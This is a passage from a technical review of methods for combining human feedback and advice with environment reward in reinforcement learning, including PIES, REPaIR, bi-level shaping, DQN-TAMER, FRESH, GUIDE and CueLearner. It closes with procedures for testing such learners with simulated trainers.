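The most direct way to test advice is to follow it and measure how much environment reward it earns. Satsangi and Behboudian (2023) add this test to PIES in *Bandit-Based Policy Invariant Explicit Shaping for Incorporating External Advice in Reinforcement Learning*. Without it, the designer has to choose how fast the advice fades before knowing whether the advice is good. At the start of each episode, the agent picks either the policy it has learned from environment reward or the one it has learned from the advice. It follows that policy for the episode and adds the return to the policy's record. This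 is a two-armed bandit problem, a repeated choice between two options with unknown payoffs.

Standard bandit algorithms assume that each option's average payoff stays the same, but the payoff from the agent's own policy starts low and rises as the policy improves. Satsangi and Behboudian give an example with one option that always pays 0.5 on average and another whose payoff rises by 0.01 each time the agent chooses it, up to a limit. If the limit is 0.95, the rising option pays more than 0.5 after about 50 choices, but the average of its past payoffs takes about 100 choices to reach 0.5. Until then, an agent that chooses at random in 10 per cent of episodes, and otherwise takes the option with the higher average, tries the rising option in only 5 per cent of episodes. It therefore needs about 2,000 episodes to discover the better option, twice the length of the experiment.

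They propose three rules for choosing between the advice and the agent's own policy. Lazy PIES chooses at random until the average return from the advice falls below the average from the agent's policy, then drops the advice permanently. Racing PIES also chooses at random, but drops the advice only when its predictions indicate with confidence that the advice will yield lower returns over the remaining episodes. UCB-PIES uses similar predictions but always picks the policy with the higher optimistic estimate. The predictions come from small neural networks constrained so that predicted returns never fall as the agent gains experience.

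One test used a 20 by 20 grid in which the agent earned 100 for reaching the goal and lost 0.1 for each step. The advice led the agent to a nearer corner, where the episode ended with a reward of 5. Following the advice earned about 3 per episode, while an untrained agent that ran out of time after 2,000 steps earned −200. A direct trip to the goal earned about 96, so the agent needed more than two such trips after each failure to bring its average back above 3. The standard algorithm kept following the advice. UCB-PIES found the optimal policy almost as quickly as an agent without advice, and Racing PIES found it more slowly.

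All three rules sped up learning when the advice led towards the goal. When the advice led directly away from the goal, Lazy PIES ignored it from the start, while the other two rules were slowed a little. The rules also helped on cart pole, and UCB-PIES helped on the Atari game Pong. None of the tests used a human trainer, and on cart pole the advice came from an agent already trained on the task.

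Lazy PIES can discard good advice because of one unlucky episode. With the noise in the two-option test, advice worth 0.5 would lose its first comparison with a beginner's policy worth 0 about 13 per cent of the time. Such errors are most likely at the beginning, when losing good advice does the most harm, though Satsangi and Behboudian expect them to be rare.

The two more cautious rules assume that the return from each policy does not depend on how often the agent chooses the other. This conflicts with the purpose of advice, because good advice helps mainly by producing experience that the agent learns from. The rules' confidence limits also assume that successive predictions are independent, although the networks learn from overlapping data.

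All three rules also accept or reject the advice as a whole for each episode. If the corridor trainer were right in cell 1 and wrong in cell 2, the agent could avoid the mistake only by rejecting the good advice too. Satsangi and Behboudian suggest making the choice separately for each state and action but did not test this.

### Keeping, discarding and inverting feedback

Kessler Faulkner, Short and Thomaz, in *Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Inaccurate Feedback*, look for mistakes in particular places. Their method, REPaIR, filters each piece of feedback before an algorithm such as Advise or action biasing uses it. For every combination of state, action and feedback, the agent records the highest total reward of any episode in which the combination occurred. Its trust in approval is

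(highest total for this combination − lowest recorded total) / (highest recorded total − lowest recorded total)

and its trust in disapproval is 1 minus this number. REPaIR keeps feedback if the trust is above an upper threshold, inverts it if the trust is below a lower one, and otherwise discards it.

In a corridor with a time limit and a small cost per step, this would detect the mistake of the trainer who disapproves of moving right in cell 2. Every successful episode includes that move, so the move has the highest recorded total. REPaIR gives the disapproval a trust of 0 and turns the disapproval into approval.

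The same calculation distinguishes disasters from successes well, but wasted steps barely change its result, so it can invert correct feedback about them. In Kessler Faulkner and colleagues' simulated task, an agent had to put four objects in one bin and two in another, then end the task. Finishing correctly gave a reward of 100, and each earlier step gave −1. A perfect episode totals 94, and one in which the agent needlessly removes an object and puts it back totals 92. If the recorded totals range from −110 to 94, an action whose best episode totaled 92 scores 0.99. A trainer who correctly disapproves of removing the object therefore gets a trust of 0.01, and with a lower threshold of 0.05, REPaIR converts the disapproval into praise.

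Kessler Faulkner and colleagues varied the proportion of states in which the feedback was correct. They compared agents using REPaIR at one fixed trust setting with agents without it at ten trust settings. Each cell shows the percentage of those ten settings that REPaIR significantly beat, followed by the percentage that significantly beat REPaIR.

| States with correct feedback | Control sharing | Action biasing | Advise |
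| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 70 / 20 | 70 / 20 | 50 / 40 |
| 20% | 70 / 20 | 70 / 10 | 60 / 0 |
| 40% | 80 / 0 | 100 / 0 | 100 / 0 |
| 60% | 0 / 40 | 30 / 40 | 50 / 30 |
| 80% | 0 / 40 | 30 / 30 | 50 / 20 |
| 100% | 30 / 50 | 10 / 60 | 60 / 30 |

They report that REPaIR matched or improved performance at 83 per cent of the quality levels for control sharing and action biasing, and at all of them for Advise. These figures include levels at which most differences were not significant. With control sharing and feedback that was right in 60 or 80 per cent of states, REPaIR beat none of the ten settings and lost to four. It is most useful when feedback is wrong in most states, which may happen with a faulty sensor but should be unusual for a trainer who understands the task.

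They also tested REPaIR on a robot arm that had to grasp a cup, with feedback from a camera system. The system approved when the gripper moved towards the cup, but the arm completely blocked the camera's view in a quarter of the positions. Over five runs of each method, the area under the learning curve was 1,788 for REPaIR, 1,680 for Advise with C at 0.8, and 1,027 for Advise with C at 0.2. The differences were not significant (p = 0.44).

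### Learning the weights from their effect on return

In *bi-level optimisation*, the agent learns how much weight to give the added reward in the same way that it learns to act, by following a gradient. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Utilize Shaping Rewards*, multiply a given shaping reward f by a weight z that can differ for every state and action:

combined reward = R(s, a) + z(s, a) f(s, a)

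An inner loop trains the policy on the combined reward. An outer loop then changes the weights so that the resulting policy collects more environment reward. Predicted approval could serve as the shaping reward f, although Hu and colleagues used programmed rewards.

The outer loop needs to know how a change in z affects the return, and z acts only through the policy. By the chain rule,

change in return per unit of z = (change in return per unit of θ) × (change in θ per unit of z)

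where θ stands for the policy's parameters. Take cell 2 of the corridor, with action values fixed at 1 for right and 0.81 for left. The agent moves right with probability p = 1/(1 + e^−θ), and θ starts at 0, so p is 0.5. The trainer wrongly gives 1 for moving left, and z starts at 1.

In the inner loop, the gradient of the combined return is p(1 − p) times the difference between the two actions' combined returns, or 0.25 × [1 − (0.81 + z)]. With a step size of 1, θ falls to −0.20 and the probability of moving right drops to 0.45. Each extra unit of z would lower θ by another 0.25.

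The outer loop uses only the environment reward. At the new policy, raising θ increases the true return at a rate of about 0.2475 × 0.19 = 0.047. Multiplying by −0.25 gives −0.012, so the outer loop reduces z. It keeps reducing z below zero, because a negative weight turns the bad advice into a push towards the goal.

Hu and colleagues saw this on cart pole, where an agent could keep the pole up for at most 200 steps. They penalised the agent by 0.1 whenever it pushed the cart in the direction that steadies the pole. Agents that added this penalty directly performed poorly throughout. The bi-level method has three versions, which approximate the gradient in different ways. When the force could take any value, two of them reached about 180 steps and the third reached 130. The learned weights were negative, and new agents that started with these weights learned faster and ended up better than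 agents with no shaping reward.

When the shaping reward was helpful everywhere or harmful everywhere, a single learned weight worked faster than any of the three versions with state-dependent weights. State-dependent weights did best when the reward was helpful while the pole leaned right and harmful while it leaned left. A designer who expects a trainer to be equally reliable everywhere can therefore use a single weight.

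Following the effect of a single policy update, as in the corridor example, can favour weights that help immediately but not in the long run. Gupta, Chandak and colleagues (2023), in *Behavior Alignment via Reward Function Optimization*, instead calculate how the weights affect the policy that the inner loop finally reaches. At that point the inner gradient, G(θ, φ), is zero, where φ stands for the weights. If φ changes slightly, θ must change just enough to keep G at zero, which gives

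dθ/dφ = −(∂G/∂θ)⁻¹ (∂G/∂φ)

The agent can compute this without storing the steps that led to the final policy. The formula assumes that the inner loop converges and that the matrix ∂G/∂θ is invertible. The method approximates the inverse because calculating it exactly takes too much computation for large networks. The outer loop also learns a discount factor and favours small values, which encourages combined rewards that quickly show whether an action was good.

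Gupta and colleagues tested the method, called BARFI, with helpful and misleading bonuses. The maximum score is 500 in cart pole and about 1 in Mountain Car.

| Use of the bonus | Cart pole, helpful | Cart pole, harmful | Mountain Car, helpful | Mountain Car, bonus for speed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BARFI | 487 | 476 | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| Added directly | 499 | 9 | 0.99 | 0.63 |
| Difference of potentials | 9 | 500 | 0 | 0 |

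BARFI lost little performance when the bonus was good and avoided the collapse when it was bad. The last row is not a fair test of potentials. The bonuses on cart pole depended on the action, and a potential that depends on the action has to be added back when the agent chooses, but the formula Gupta and colleagues used leaves out that step. The same omission turned the corridor agent away from the goal, so it may explain why the helpful bonus failed here and the harmful one succeeded.

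A bi-level method still needs environment reward to evaluate the advice. In a long corridor, every estimate of the true return is 0 until the agent first reaches the goal. The outer gradient is therefore also 0, and the weights stay at their starting values. This is the period when bad advice can do most to keep the agent away from the goal. BARFI begins with a warm-up phase in which it simply adds the bonus to the reward, so it has no protection against bad advice during that phase.

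A rising return does not guarantee that the final policy is optimal, since gradient methods can settle on weights that are only locally best. Weights learned from return can still preserve the optimal policy, although Bahrpeyma's review contains no theorem to show this. If a designer applies a learned weight to a state potential in the form that Devlin and Kudenko proved safe, the optimal policy stays the same however the weight changes.

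That weight would be hard to learn. Gupta and colleagues prove that a state potential leaves the average policy-gradient update unchanged. For the learners in their experiments, changing the weight would therefore not change the next policy on average, and the outer loop would have almost no effect to measure. SARSA and Q-learning are more promising because a potential does affect how they explore, so the weight could make them learn faster.

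## Combining the signals in deep reinforcement learning

A deep Q-network (DQN) does Q-learning with a neural network instead of a table. The network learns features from raw inputs such as screen images instead of relying on a designer to supply them, but each update changes the estimates for many states and actions. Suppose the network represents the two moves in cell 2 of the corridor by feature vectors of length 1 with a dot product of 0.9. If only the last layer changes, an update that raises the value of moving right by 0.5 also raises the value of moving left by 0.45. The gap between the moves therefore grows by only 0.05, compared with 0.5 in a table. The trainer's advice decides the choice while that gap is small, so both the benefit of good advice and the harm from mistakes last longer.

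Like Deep TAMER, DQN has a replay buffer. It stores transitions (each a state, action, reward and next state), so the agent can learn many times from a single arrival at the goal. If the stored reward includes approval, it can become out of date, because the weight or the feedback model may change after the agent stores it.

### Old approval in stored rewards

Suppose an agent in the corridor adds βĤ to its reward, where Ĥ is 1 for moving right and 0 for moving left. The designer lowers β steadily from 1 to 0 over 100,000 steps, and the buffer keeps the latest 100,000 transitions. When β reaches zero, the stored rewards still include the bonus at an average weight of 0.5. Turning back before the goal is optimal whenever the weight exceeds about 0.27, so the agent keeps learning to turn back, even though new rewards no longer include the bonus. If the agent makes each move at a steady rate,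 the average weight falls below 0.27 after about another 27,000 steps.

The agent can avoid this by storing only the environment reward and computing the bonus with the current β and Ĥ each time it samples a transition. Lee, Smith and Abbeel (2021) did something similar in *PEBBLE*, where agents learned entirely from a model of a teacher's preferences. They relabelled the whole buffer each time the model changed, which significantly improved performance on a simulated four-legged walking task. *Sample Efficient Experience Replay in Non-stationary Environments* (2025) instead changes how often the agent samples each stored transition. This improved off-policy algorithms by 11.54 per cent over earlier replay methods on four simulated tasks whose conditions changed during training.

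Relabelling removes old weights from the data but does not make the current bonus safe. While β is 0.5, the loop in the corridor is optimal no matter how the agent stores its rewards.

If the shaping reward is built from potentials, relabelling has to update both terms, as with a fading potential. Suppose both cells had a potential of 1 when the agent collected its experience, and later feedback has raised the potential of cell 2 to 3. The goal's potential is 0. The agent could replay its old moves with these shaping rewards:

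| Cell and action | As first received | Only the arrival potential updated | Both potentials updated |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1, right | −0.1 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| 2, left | −0.1 | −0.1 | −2.1 |
| 2, right | −1 | −1 | −3 |

In the middle column, the agent gains 2.7 for arriving in cell 2 but loses only 1 for leaving it, so going back and forth forever is worth about 7.5 from cell 2, while finishing is worth 0. In the last column, finishing is worth −2 and turning back −2.19, which preserves the original gap of 0.19.

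Even so, each new potential changes the action values the network must learn. Here it must lower both values in cell 2 by 2 while preserving the gap of 0.19 between them. If the value of moving right has fallen by the full 2 but the value of moving left has fallen by only 1.8, the agent prefers to turn back until the value of moving left falls further.

The agent could instead store the two potentials it originally used. This reproduces the reward it received, and the shaping terms cancel along the original episode, but a random sample still mixes transitions from periods with different potentials. Bahrpeyma suggests keeping the potential fixed for a period, then clearing or reweighting the buffer before changing the potential, which loses some experience. Limiting how fast the potential changes is another compromise. Bahrpeyma found no controlled study comparing these options.

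Algorithms that discard old experience do not have stale rewards, though their reward still changes as they learn. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) notes that some researchers prefer policy-gradient methods for this reason.

Biasing the choice of action avoids the problem altogether, because approval never enters the stored reward. The agent trains Q towards

r + γ max Q(s′, a′)

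where r is the environment reward and the maximum is over Q alone. Neither β nor Ĥ appears, so an old transition remains valid after the designer changes the weight or retrains the feedback model, and the change affects the agent's next choice immediately.

The buffer still reflects the trainer's influence on what the agent tried. If bad advice kept the agent away from the goal, few stored transitions will include the goal's reward. Some deep learners also add up rewards over several steps before using an estimate of Q. Those sums include rewards from later actions that the feedback model chose, so old guidance can still affect the values unless the learner corrects for it.

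### Two networks that meet at the choice of action

Arakawa, Kobayashi and colleagues built *DQN-TAMER* in 2018 by training two separate networks. One learns Q from environment reward, as in DQN, and the other learns Ĥ from approval, as in Deep TAMER. The agent chooses

a = arg max [α_q Q(s, a) + α_h Ĥ(s, a)]

This is action biasing with a weight on each term. Both weights start at 1, and the agent multiplies α_h by 0.9999 at every step, which halves it about every 6,900 steps.

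The same schedule has very different effects on the two test tasks. In a maze of 8 by 8 squares, the agent loses 0.01 per step and receives 1 at the goal. A move in the wrong direction wastes two steps, so it lowers the return by 0.02 if we ignore discounting. If Ĥ is 1 for that move and −1 for the correct move, the incorrect feedback outweighs even an accurate Q until α_h falls below 0.01, which takes about 46,000 steps. In Taxi, where the agent picks up a passenger and drives to a destination, the agent loses 1 per step. The same mistake lowers the return by 2, so an accurate Q would outweigh the feedback almost from the start. Feedback can still help early on because Q is not yet accurate.

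A program acted as the trainer, approving moves that brought the agent closer to its target and disapproving of the rest. It measured distance in rows and columns and ignored walls, so its feedback could be wrong where the agent needed a detour. The feedback arrived zero, one or two steps late with probabilities of 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1. The agents were not given these figures, and their feedback models treated the three delays as equally likely. Arakawa and colleagues averaged 30 runs, leaving out the extremes.

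Adding feedback directly to the reward helped DQN in the maze when the feedback was immediate, but did no better than DQN alone when it was delayed. DQN-TAMER performed best with delayed and infrequent feedback, while Deep TAMER did particularly badly when feedback was rare. When feedback stopped after 30 episodes, Deep TAMER stopped improving, but DQN-TAMER continued to learn from environment reward.

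The delay result is weaker evidence for action biasing than it looks. The reward-shaping agent credited feedback to the step on which it arrived, whereas DQN-TAMER spread it over recent steps and learned a feedback model that could generalise. A fairer test would have added that model's output to the reward-shaping agent's reward.

Arakawa and colleagues also had a small robot car learn a physical maze using a person's facial expressions as feedback. A classifier counted a happy expression as approval, and anger, contempt, disgust, fear or sadness as disapproval. The classifier confused approval with disapproval about 15 per cent of the time, but the car still learned the maze. The researchers did not compare the car with one that learned without feedback, so the demonstration does not show how much the expressions helped.

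Newer systems read approval from brain activity. *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via Error-Related Human Brain Signals* (2025) uses a decoder to detect the brain's response to seeing an error in electrical recordings from the scalp. At a feedback weight of 0.3, the best of those tried, agents learned faster than with a sparse reward alone for nearly all of the twelve people whose decoders were used. *Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Neural Feedback for Human-Aligned Robot Control* (2025) reports that for several of its twelve people, agents eventually matched those trained on a dense, programmed reward. A decoder that did better than chance often sufficed.

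### A feedback network that adds to the reward

*FRESH* (Xiao, Clark and colleagues, 2020) includes the feedback model's output in the reward. The trainer reviews recorded play, slowed down if necessary, and marks actions and states as good or bad. Each label belongs to a particular frame, so delayed key presses are not a problem. The trainer can also answer "not sure" or skip the rest of a recording.

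The feedback network has shared layers and twenty separate outputs, called heads. Ten predict the best action and ten predict whether a state is good. Each head trains on a different random subset of the labels, so disagreement between heads indicates that the network is unsure. The agent learns from

environment reward + 0.2 (if it takes the predicted best action) + 0.1 (if it reaches a state predicted to be good)

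and receives each bonus only if the heads agree closely enough. Their measure of agreement on actions is odd. It takes the standard deviation of the action numbers, so a split between actions 1 and 4 counts as more uncertain than a split between actions 1 and 2, although the numbering is arbitrary.

FRESH stores the environment reward and adds the bonuses at the DQN update, so old bonuses do not accumulate in the buffer. However, the weights stay constant and the bonuses are not differences of potentials. Xiao and colleagues saw a risk, early in training, of agents going round in circles to collect approval, so they added a penalty whenever the screen barely changed between steps. They suggest converting the network's output into a potential as future work.

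They tested the method on two Atari games in which the reward arrives late, with five runs of each:

| Player | Bowling | Skiing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| FRESH | 187 | −4,400 |
| Human expert | about 154 | −4,400 |
| Deep TAMER | about 180 | not reported |
| DQN variant without feedback | 70.5 | poor |

Deep TAMER does almost as well as FRESH in Bowling without any environment reward, so most of FRESH's advantage there could come from the feedback. Skiing is better evidence for combining the signals, because FRESH outperformed a policy that only followed the feedback network. In Bowling, feedback on actions alone was nearly as good as feedback on both actions and states, while feedback on states alone was not enough. This fits Knox and Stone's finding in Mountain Car that trainers mainly provide information about actions.

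Xiao and colleagues clipped the environment reward, as is usual for Atari agents, so every positive reward became 1. In Bowling, knocking down one pin then earns as much as knocking down ten, and five approved actions together earn the same amount. The results therefore do not show that the environment reward kept its full influence.

### Continuous ratings and a stand-in for the trainer

In *GUIDE*, the trainer holds a mouse pointer over a scale while watching the agent. Its position gives a rating at every step, so the trainer can express mild approval and does not have to keep pressing keys. The system assumes a fixed delay, which its designers set at 2 seconds for a version of Bowling and 1 second for two maze games. It adds the rating to the environment reward without a separate weight:

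r = human rating + environment reward

The network that later replaces the trainer shares its image-processing layers with the networks that choose and evaluate actions. The ratings can therefore also influence the features that the agent uses to learn from reward, which DQN-TAMER prevents by using separate networks.

Fifty people with no experience of the tasks or algorithms each gave ten minutes of feedback per task, and the agents then trained for another ten minutes with the stand-in. Bowling scores were similar for all methods. In the maze games, where the agent had to find a treasure or catch a moving opponent, success rates were up to 30 per cent higher than with the same reinforcement learning algorithm alone. The fifteen people who scored highest on a set of cognitive tests trained better agents than the group as a whole. After two minutes of feedback, the agents also searched the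 treasure maze more efficiently than unaided agents, though the unaided agents eventually explored at a similar rate.

These tasks give unusual protection against the loops that reward shaping can cause. Ratings run from −1 to 1, and the maze games subtract 1 for every step, so even the highest rating only cancels the step penalty. An agent therefore cannot build up a positive total by wandering forever, and it receives 10 for reaching the target. Bowling ends after ten rolls whatever the agent does.

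Even in the mazes, approval can change which route is best. Two disapproved steps, each rated −1, give a combined reward of −4, while three steps rated 0 give −3, so the agent would prefer the longer route. GUIDE has no schedule that removes this effect.

### Turning ratings into comparisons

Ji and Chen (2025), in *Pref-GUIDE*, looked for changing standards in the recordings from the fifty GUIDE trainers. They found short clips from the same session that looked nearly identical but had very different ratings. This fits a change in standards, but careless rating would produce much the same pattern.

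Their remedy is to compare ratings only within five seconds of each other. Each window contains ten clips, which make 45 pairs. If two ratings differ by less than 5 per cent of the full range, the pair counts as a tie. Otherwise the clip with the higher rating wins. A reward model r then learns to predict the winner with the formula

P(A beats B) = exp[r(A)] / (exp[r(A)] + exp[r(B)])

If the trainer becomes stricter and all ratings fall by 0.3, the comparisons within each window stay the same.

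The formula also leaves the overall level of the rewards undetermined, because adding the same constant to both r(A) and r(B) does not change the probability. A designer who adds r to an environment reward has to choose the constant some other way, because it then affects which behavior is worth more. In the corridor, an extra 0.2 for every move makes finishing from cell 2 worth 1.2 and moving back and forth forever worth 2.

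Ji and Chen trained a model for each of the fifty people. In a second version, all fifty models voted on each pair of clips, and the share of votes became the label for a new model. If 40 models voted for one clip, its label was 0.8. These labels preserve the degree of agreement, and they worked better than labels that recorded only which clip won the majority.

The agents had already trained with live feedback. Only the stand-in was replaced, and the agents then trained for 15 more minutes in Bowling and 50 in each maze game. For the fifteen people with the best test scores, individual comparison models beat GUIDE's stand-in on all three tasks. Across all fifty people, the individual models did slightly worse than GUIDE in the treasure maze. The voting version did best in both groups and outperformed a reward experts had designed for the maze games. Training a single model on everyone's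 data worked better than voting in Bowling but not in the mazes.

Voting also made the two groups' results similar. Ji and Chen take this as a sign that the method depends less on the quality of the individual trainer. But models from all fifty people supplied the votes, so the agents in both groups learned from much the same judgments. The comparison does not show how well voting would work with fifteen people, or with fifteen poor trainers.

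*Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also extends comparisons, by training the reward model on people's reasons as well as their preferences. It adds the model's weighted output to the environment reward and tests whether the resulting behaviour fits human preferences better than behaviour learned from the environment reward alone. The human reward is part of the goal, so its effect on the agent's policy is meant to last.

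### Corrections that guide exploration

Schiavi, Cramariuc and colleagues (2025), in *CueLearner*, ask the trainer how to improve an action instead of how good it was. For a walking robot, the trainer might answer that its direction should be more clockwise, more anticlockwise or unchanged. A neural network φ learns to predict this correction, and the agent applies it repeatedly:

new action = old action + φ(state, old action)

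The correction process stops when the corrections become small or after a set number of rounds. If the robot starts 50 degrees too far left and each predicted correction is 20 degrees, two rounds leave it 10 degrees off. The feedback model can therefore suggest an action the trainer never had to specify.

The agent uses these corrections in every second episode and learns on its own in the others. This resembles control sharing, except that control changes between episodes instead of between steps. The agent stores both kinds of episode in the replay buffer. The designer ends the guidance after a fixed number of episodes, but the stored rewards do not become outdated because they come only from the environment.

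Schiavi and colleagues tested the method on simulated billiards and on a four-legged robot that had to reach a goal without collisions. Programs supplied the labels, and each result is an average over five runs. The table shows how many labels each kind of guidance needed to be effective.

| Guidance | Billiards | Robot navigation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Corrections | 500 to 1,000 | 350 to 500 |
| Good or bad labels | about five times as many | almost ten times as many |
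| Demonstrations | about as many | 50 to 100 |

In billiards, the corrections cut the number of training steps by about a third. In navigation, the agent learned almost nothing without guidance. Simply walking towards the goal worked well, which is probably why so few demonstrations were enough.

The large gap between corrections and good-or-bad labels partly reflects how the program assigned the labels. In billiards, it called an action good only if it was within 5 degrees of the correct direction. A random shot meets that standard about one time in 36, and otherwise the trainee learns only that the shot was bad. A correction is informative after every poor shot. A trainer who praised nearly right shots, as people often do, might narrow the gap.

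Only the navigation task tests learning from delayed reward, because the billiards agent used a discount factor of 0. The navigation agent also learned from multi-step returns, so guided actions could affect its value estimates while those episodes remained in the buffer. In the final experiment, the researchers themselves gave 500 labels in under 40 minutes, trained a policy in simulation and used it to steer a real robot through several obstacle courses with few collisions.

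The same corrections can repair a policy after training, but only if the necessary changes are small. When Schiavi and colleagues rotated the robot's distance sensor by 15 degrees, its success rate fell from 93 to 72 per cent, and corrections learned from 500 labels raised it to 82 per cent. In a very different building, with narrow corridors and doorways, the original policy succeeded 68 per cent of the time. Allowing corrections of up to 180 degrees lowered this to 61 per cent and raised the collision rate from 4 to 21 per cent. A planning program allowed the same range of corrections reached 93 per cent, so the necessary corrections existed but the feedback model had not learned them.

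## Testing whether the combination helps and finding out why it fails

Several comparisons so far did not rule out simpler explanations. Sridharan never tried a constant weight, and the reward-shaping agent that *DQN-TAMER* beat had no feedback model. A designer can rule out most such explanations with a few extra runs.

### A test procedure

Two of these runs use only one signal, either the feedback model or the environment reward. If the combined learner does not beat both, the designer could have dropped a signal. Under action biasing, one program can produce all three agents. In DQN-TAMER, setting the weight on Ĥ to zero gives an ordinary DQN, and setting the weight on Q to zero gives Deep TAMER. Sharing a program also helps to find bugs, because with β at zero and the same random seed, the combined learner should make the same choices as the baseline.

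All the agents need the same amount of tuning. Suppose a designer tries six equally good values of β and reports the best average. Chance alone puts that average about 1.3 standard errors above its true value, while a baseline run at a single setting gets no such advantage. Rerunning the chosen setting with new random seeds removes the advantage.

If the influence changes over time or between states, another run should hold it constant. Bahrpeyma recommends freezing the adaptive part of any shaping method in this way, because a gain might come from the guidance alone and not from the way its influence changes.

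Agents can rank differently on early, cumulative and final performance. Suppose one agent scores 60 in every episode, while another improves steadily from 0 to 100 over its first 100 episodes and then stays there. After 100 episodes, the first agent has a total of 6,000 points and the second has about 5,000, but after 200 episodes the first has 12,000 and the second about 15,000. The designer should therefore fix the length of the run in advance and report all three measures. Once both baselines are available, the designer can test the combined learner against Knox and Stone's four criteria, which require it to earn more reward than each baseline, both over the whole run and at its end.

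Muslimani and Taylor (2024), in *Leveraging Sub-Optimal Data for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, froze the policy every 10,000 training steps and scored it over ten episodes without exploration. They reported the final return and the area under the learning curve separately, but counted an experiment as a success if either improved significantly. Because each measure was tested at the 5 per cent level, a useless method would succeed in up to 10 per cent of experiments. Their method succeeded in 23 of 36, far more than chance would explain, but someone running only one experiment should choose the main measure beforehand.

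The designer should run this frozen test twice on a combined learner, once with the agent acting as it normally does and once with β set to zero. The second score shows how much the agent has learned for itself. On a physical robot, the designer should also record the reward during training, since a frozen test leaves out the mistakes the agent makes while learning.

The sweep over β should run from values too small to change any of the agent's choices to values large enough that the agent just copies the feedback model. The whole curve is worth reporting because someone with a new task won't know the best value in advance.

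The next run replaces the trainer with one who is wrong, and keeps every setting that the designer chose with the good trainer. Behboudian and colleagues instead chose a separate decay length for their bad expert, so their tests of PIES show that the agent can recover, but not what the good expert's schedule would have cost. One way to measure that cost is

recovery cost = Σ (baseline's return − agent's return), summed over episodes until the agent catches up

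A trainer who is wrong everywhere is a poor test alone, because a method that can learn a negative weight turns reversed advice into good advice. A trainer who is wrong in one region, like the one who mistakes the goal for a hazard, is harder to handle and probably more realistic.

The results should weigh the time a person spends training the agent against the time saved by running fewer episodes. Suppose ten minutes of human training saves 500 episodes. If a simulator can run those episodes in one minute, the training makes the whole process nine minutes longer, but if each episode takes a minute on a robot, it saves more than eight hours.

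The number of labels is a poor measure of how much time people spend giving feedback. In Muslimani and Taylor's study with human participants, a trial with a budget of 40 or 48 preferences took 1 to 1.5 hours. In *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*, Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor (2026) had people rate 159 short clips in one task or 115 in another, and the whole study took about an hour. They also point out that each preference requires a person to judge two clips, so giving the same number of preferences and ratings doesn't take the same amount of work.

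### Building a simulated trainer

No one can sit through hundreds of training runs, so most of this testing needs a program in the trainer's place. The program starts from a rule that recognises good actions, such as the one in DQN-TAMER that approves of moves towards the goal. At each time step it then does four things:

1. It stays silent with a set probability.
2. If it responds, it applies the rule to get +1 or −1.
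3. It reverses the sign with a set probability of error.
4. It draws a delay and delivers the signal that many steps later.

It may also stop for good after a set time. DQN-TAMER's simulations included silence, delay and stopping, but no random reversals.

Delayed feedback can do as much damage as wrong feedback. DQN-TAMER's simulated trainer responded immediately 30 per cent of the time. Suppose an agent credits each signal to the step on which it arrives, and each action has an independent 50 per cent chance of being good. The immediate signals are all correct and the late ones are correct for the current action half the time, so 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 65 per cent of the labels are right. A trainer who makes no mistakes therefore produces as many wrong labels as one who always responds immediately but is wrong 35 per cent of the time. The damage is smaller when the agent repeats an action for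 several steps, because a late signal then usually arrives while the agent is still taking the action it refers to.

*An Evaluation Methodology for Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Simulated Users* (Bignold, Cruz and colleagues, 2021) sets out a protocol for such tests. The designer chooses which human characteristics to imitate, builds the learner, and then varies the characteristics one at a time or together. The paper lists seven characteristics, which are accuracy, availability, delay, shifting aims, a preference for praise or blame, preconceptions about the agent, and limited knowledge. A simulated user can imitate limited knowledge, for example, by giving feedback in only part of the state space.

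Their own experiment varied the accuracy and availability of feedback from 0 to 100 per cent in steps of 20, giving 36 simulated trainers with 100 runs each. The task was Mountain Car, and the feedback rule was to approve when the car accelerated in the direction it was already moving. The learner added each +1 or −1 to the environment reward. Performance fell most sharply when accuracy dropped to 40 per cent, and the learner had no way to recover if the bad feedback continued.

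A short calculation explains the position of that drop. If the trainer responds with probability v and is right with probability c, a good action earns an average bonus of

v(2c − 1)

With feedback at every step, the bonus is 0.2 at 60 per cent accuracy and −0.2 at 40 per cent. It changes sign between these two neighbouring points on the grid, so the trainer begins to reward the wrong action. A designer who repeats the test with a fading weight should also test accuracies close to 50 per cent, where the signal is weakest.

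Bignold and colleagues acknowledge that a simulated trainer needs at least part of a solution before it can judge anything, so the tests cover only tasks that someone already understands. Random errors are also easier to handle than a person's consistent mistakes.

### How real trainers differ

The same group had tested real people on Mountain Car. For *Human Engagement Providing Evaluative and Informative Advice for Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (2020), Bignold, Cruz and colleagues recruited twenty students with no machine learning experience and explained the optimal strategy to them. Ten judged the car's last action, and ten told it which way to accelerate next. Those who gave directions were almost twice as accurate as those who judged.

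Delay is the likely reason. A late instruction is still correct because the best direction usually stays the same from one step to the next. But an untrained car changes its action often, so a late judgment is applied to a different action from the one the person meant. The accuracy of the judgments also varied widely from state to state with no obvious pattern, whereas the later simulations used a uniform error rate.

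On average, 66 per cent of the judgments were positive. An unbiased trainer would also approve about that often if the car acted correctly two thirds of the time, so Bignold and colleagues are too quick to count anything above 50 per cent as a bias towards praise. Measuring bias requires comparing the share of praise with the share of good actions.

Kharyal and colleagues compare people's judgments with the environment reward more directly. Eight participants rated recorded clips of Hopper, Reacher (in which a robot arm moves to a target), or both. Each participant chose how many rating classes to use, and the numbers ranged from 4 to 12. Participants often gave different ratings to clips with similar environment returns, and some put only one clip in a class. For Reacher, Kharyal and colleagues also simulated ratings from fixed bands of return, with equal numbers of clips in each class.

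Part of the disagreement between people's ratings and the environment return may be deliberate. The instructions for Reacher favoured slow, controlled movements and clips in which the arm stayed near the target, and people may have weighed these differently from the reward function. People may also have rated inconsistently. Showing each person a few clips twice would help to separate the two causes, since someone who consistently applies different standards should give the same rating both times.

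The uneven classes matter because the method, R4, learns from draws of one clip per class. It ranks the clips in each draw by their predicted returns and adjusts its reward model to reduce the squared gaps between these ranks and the ratings. A clip alone in its class therefore appears in every draw, while a clip in a class of 40 appears in one draw out of 40 on average. One careless rating can have a large effect on the reward model, and a simulation with balanced classes would never reveal this.

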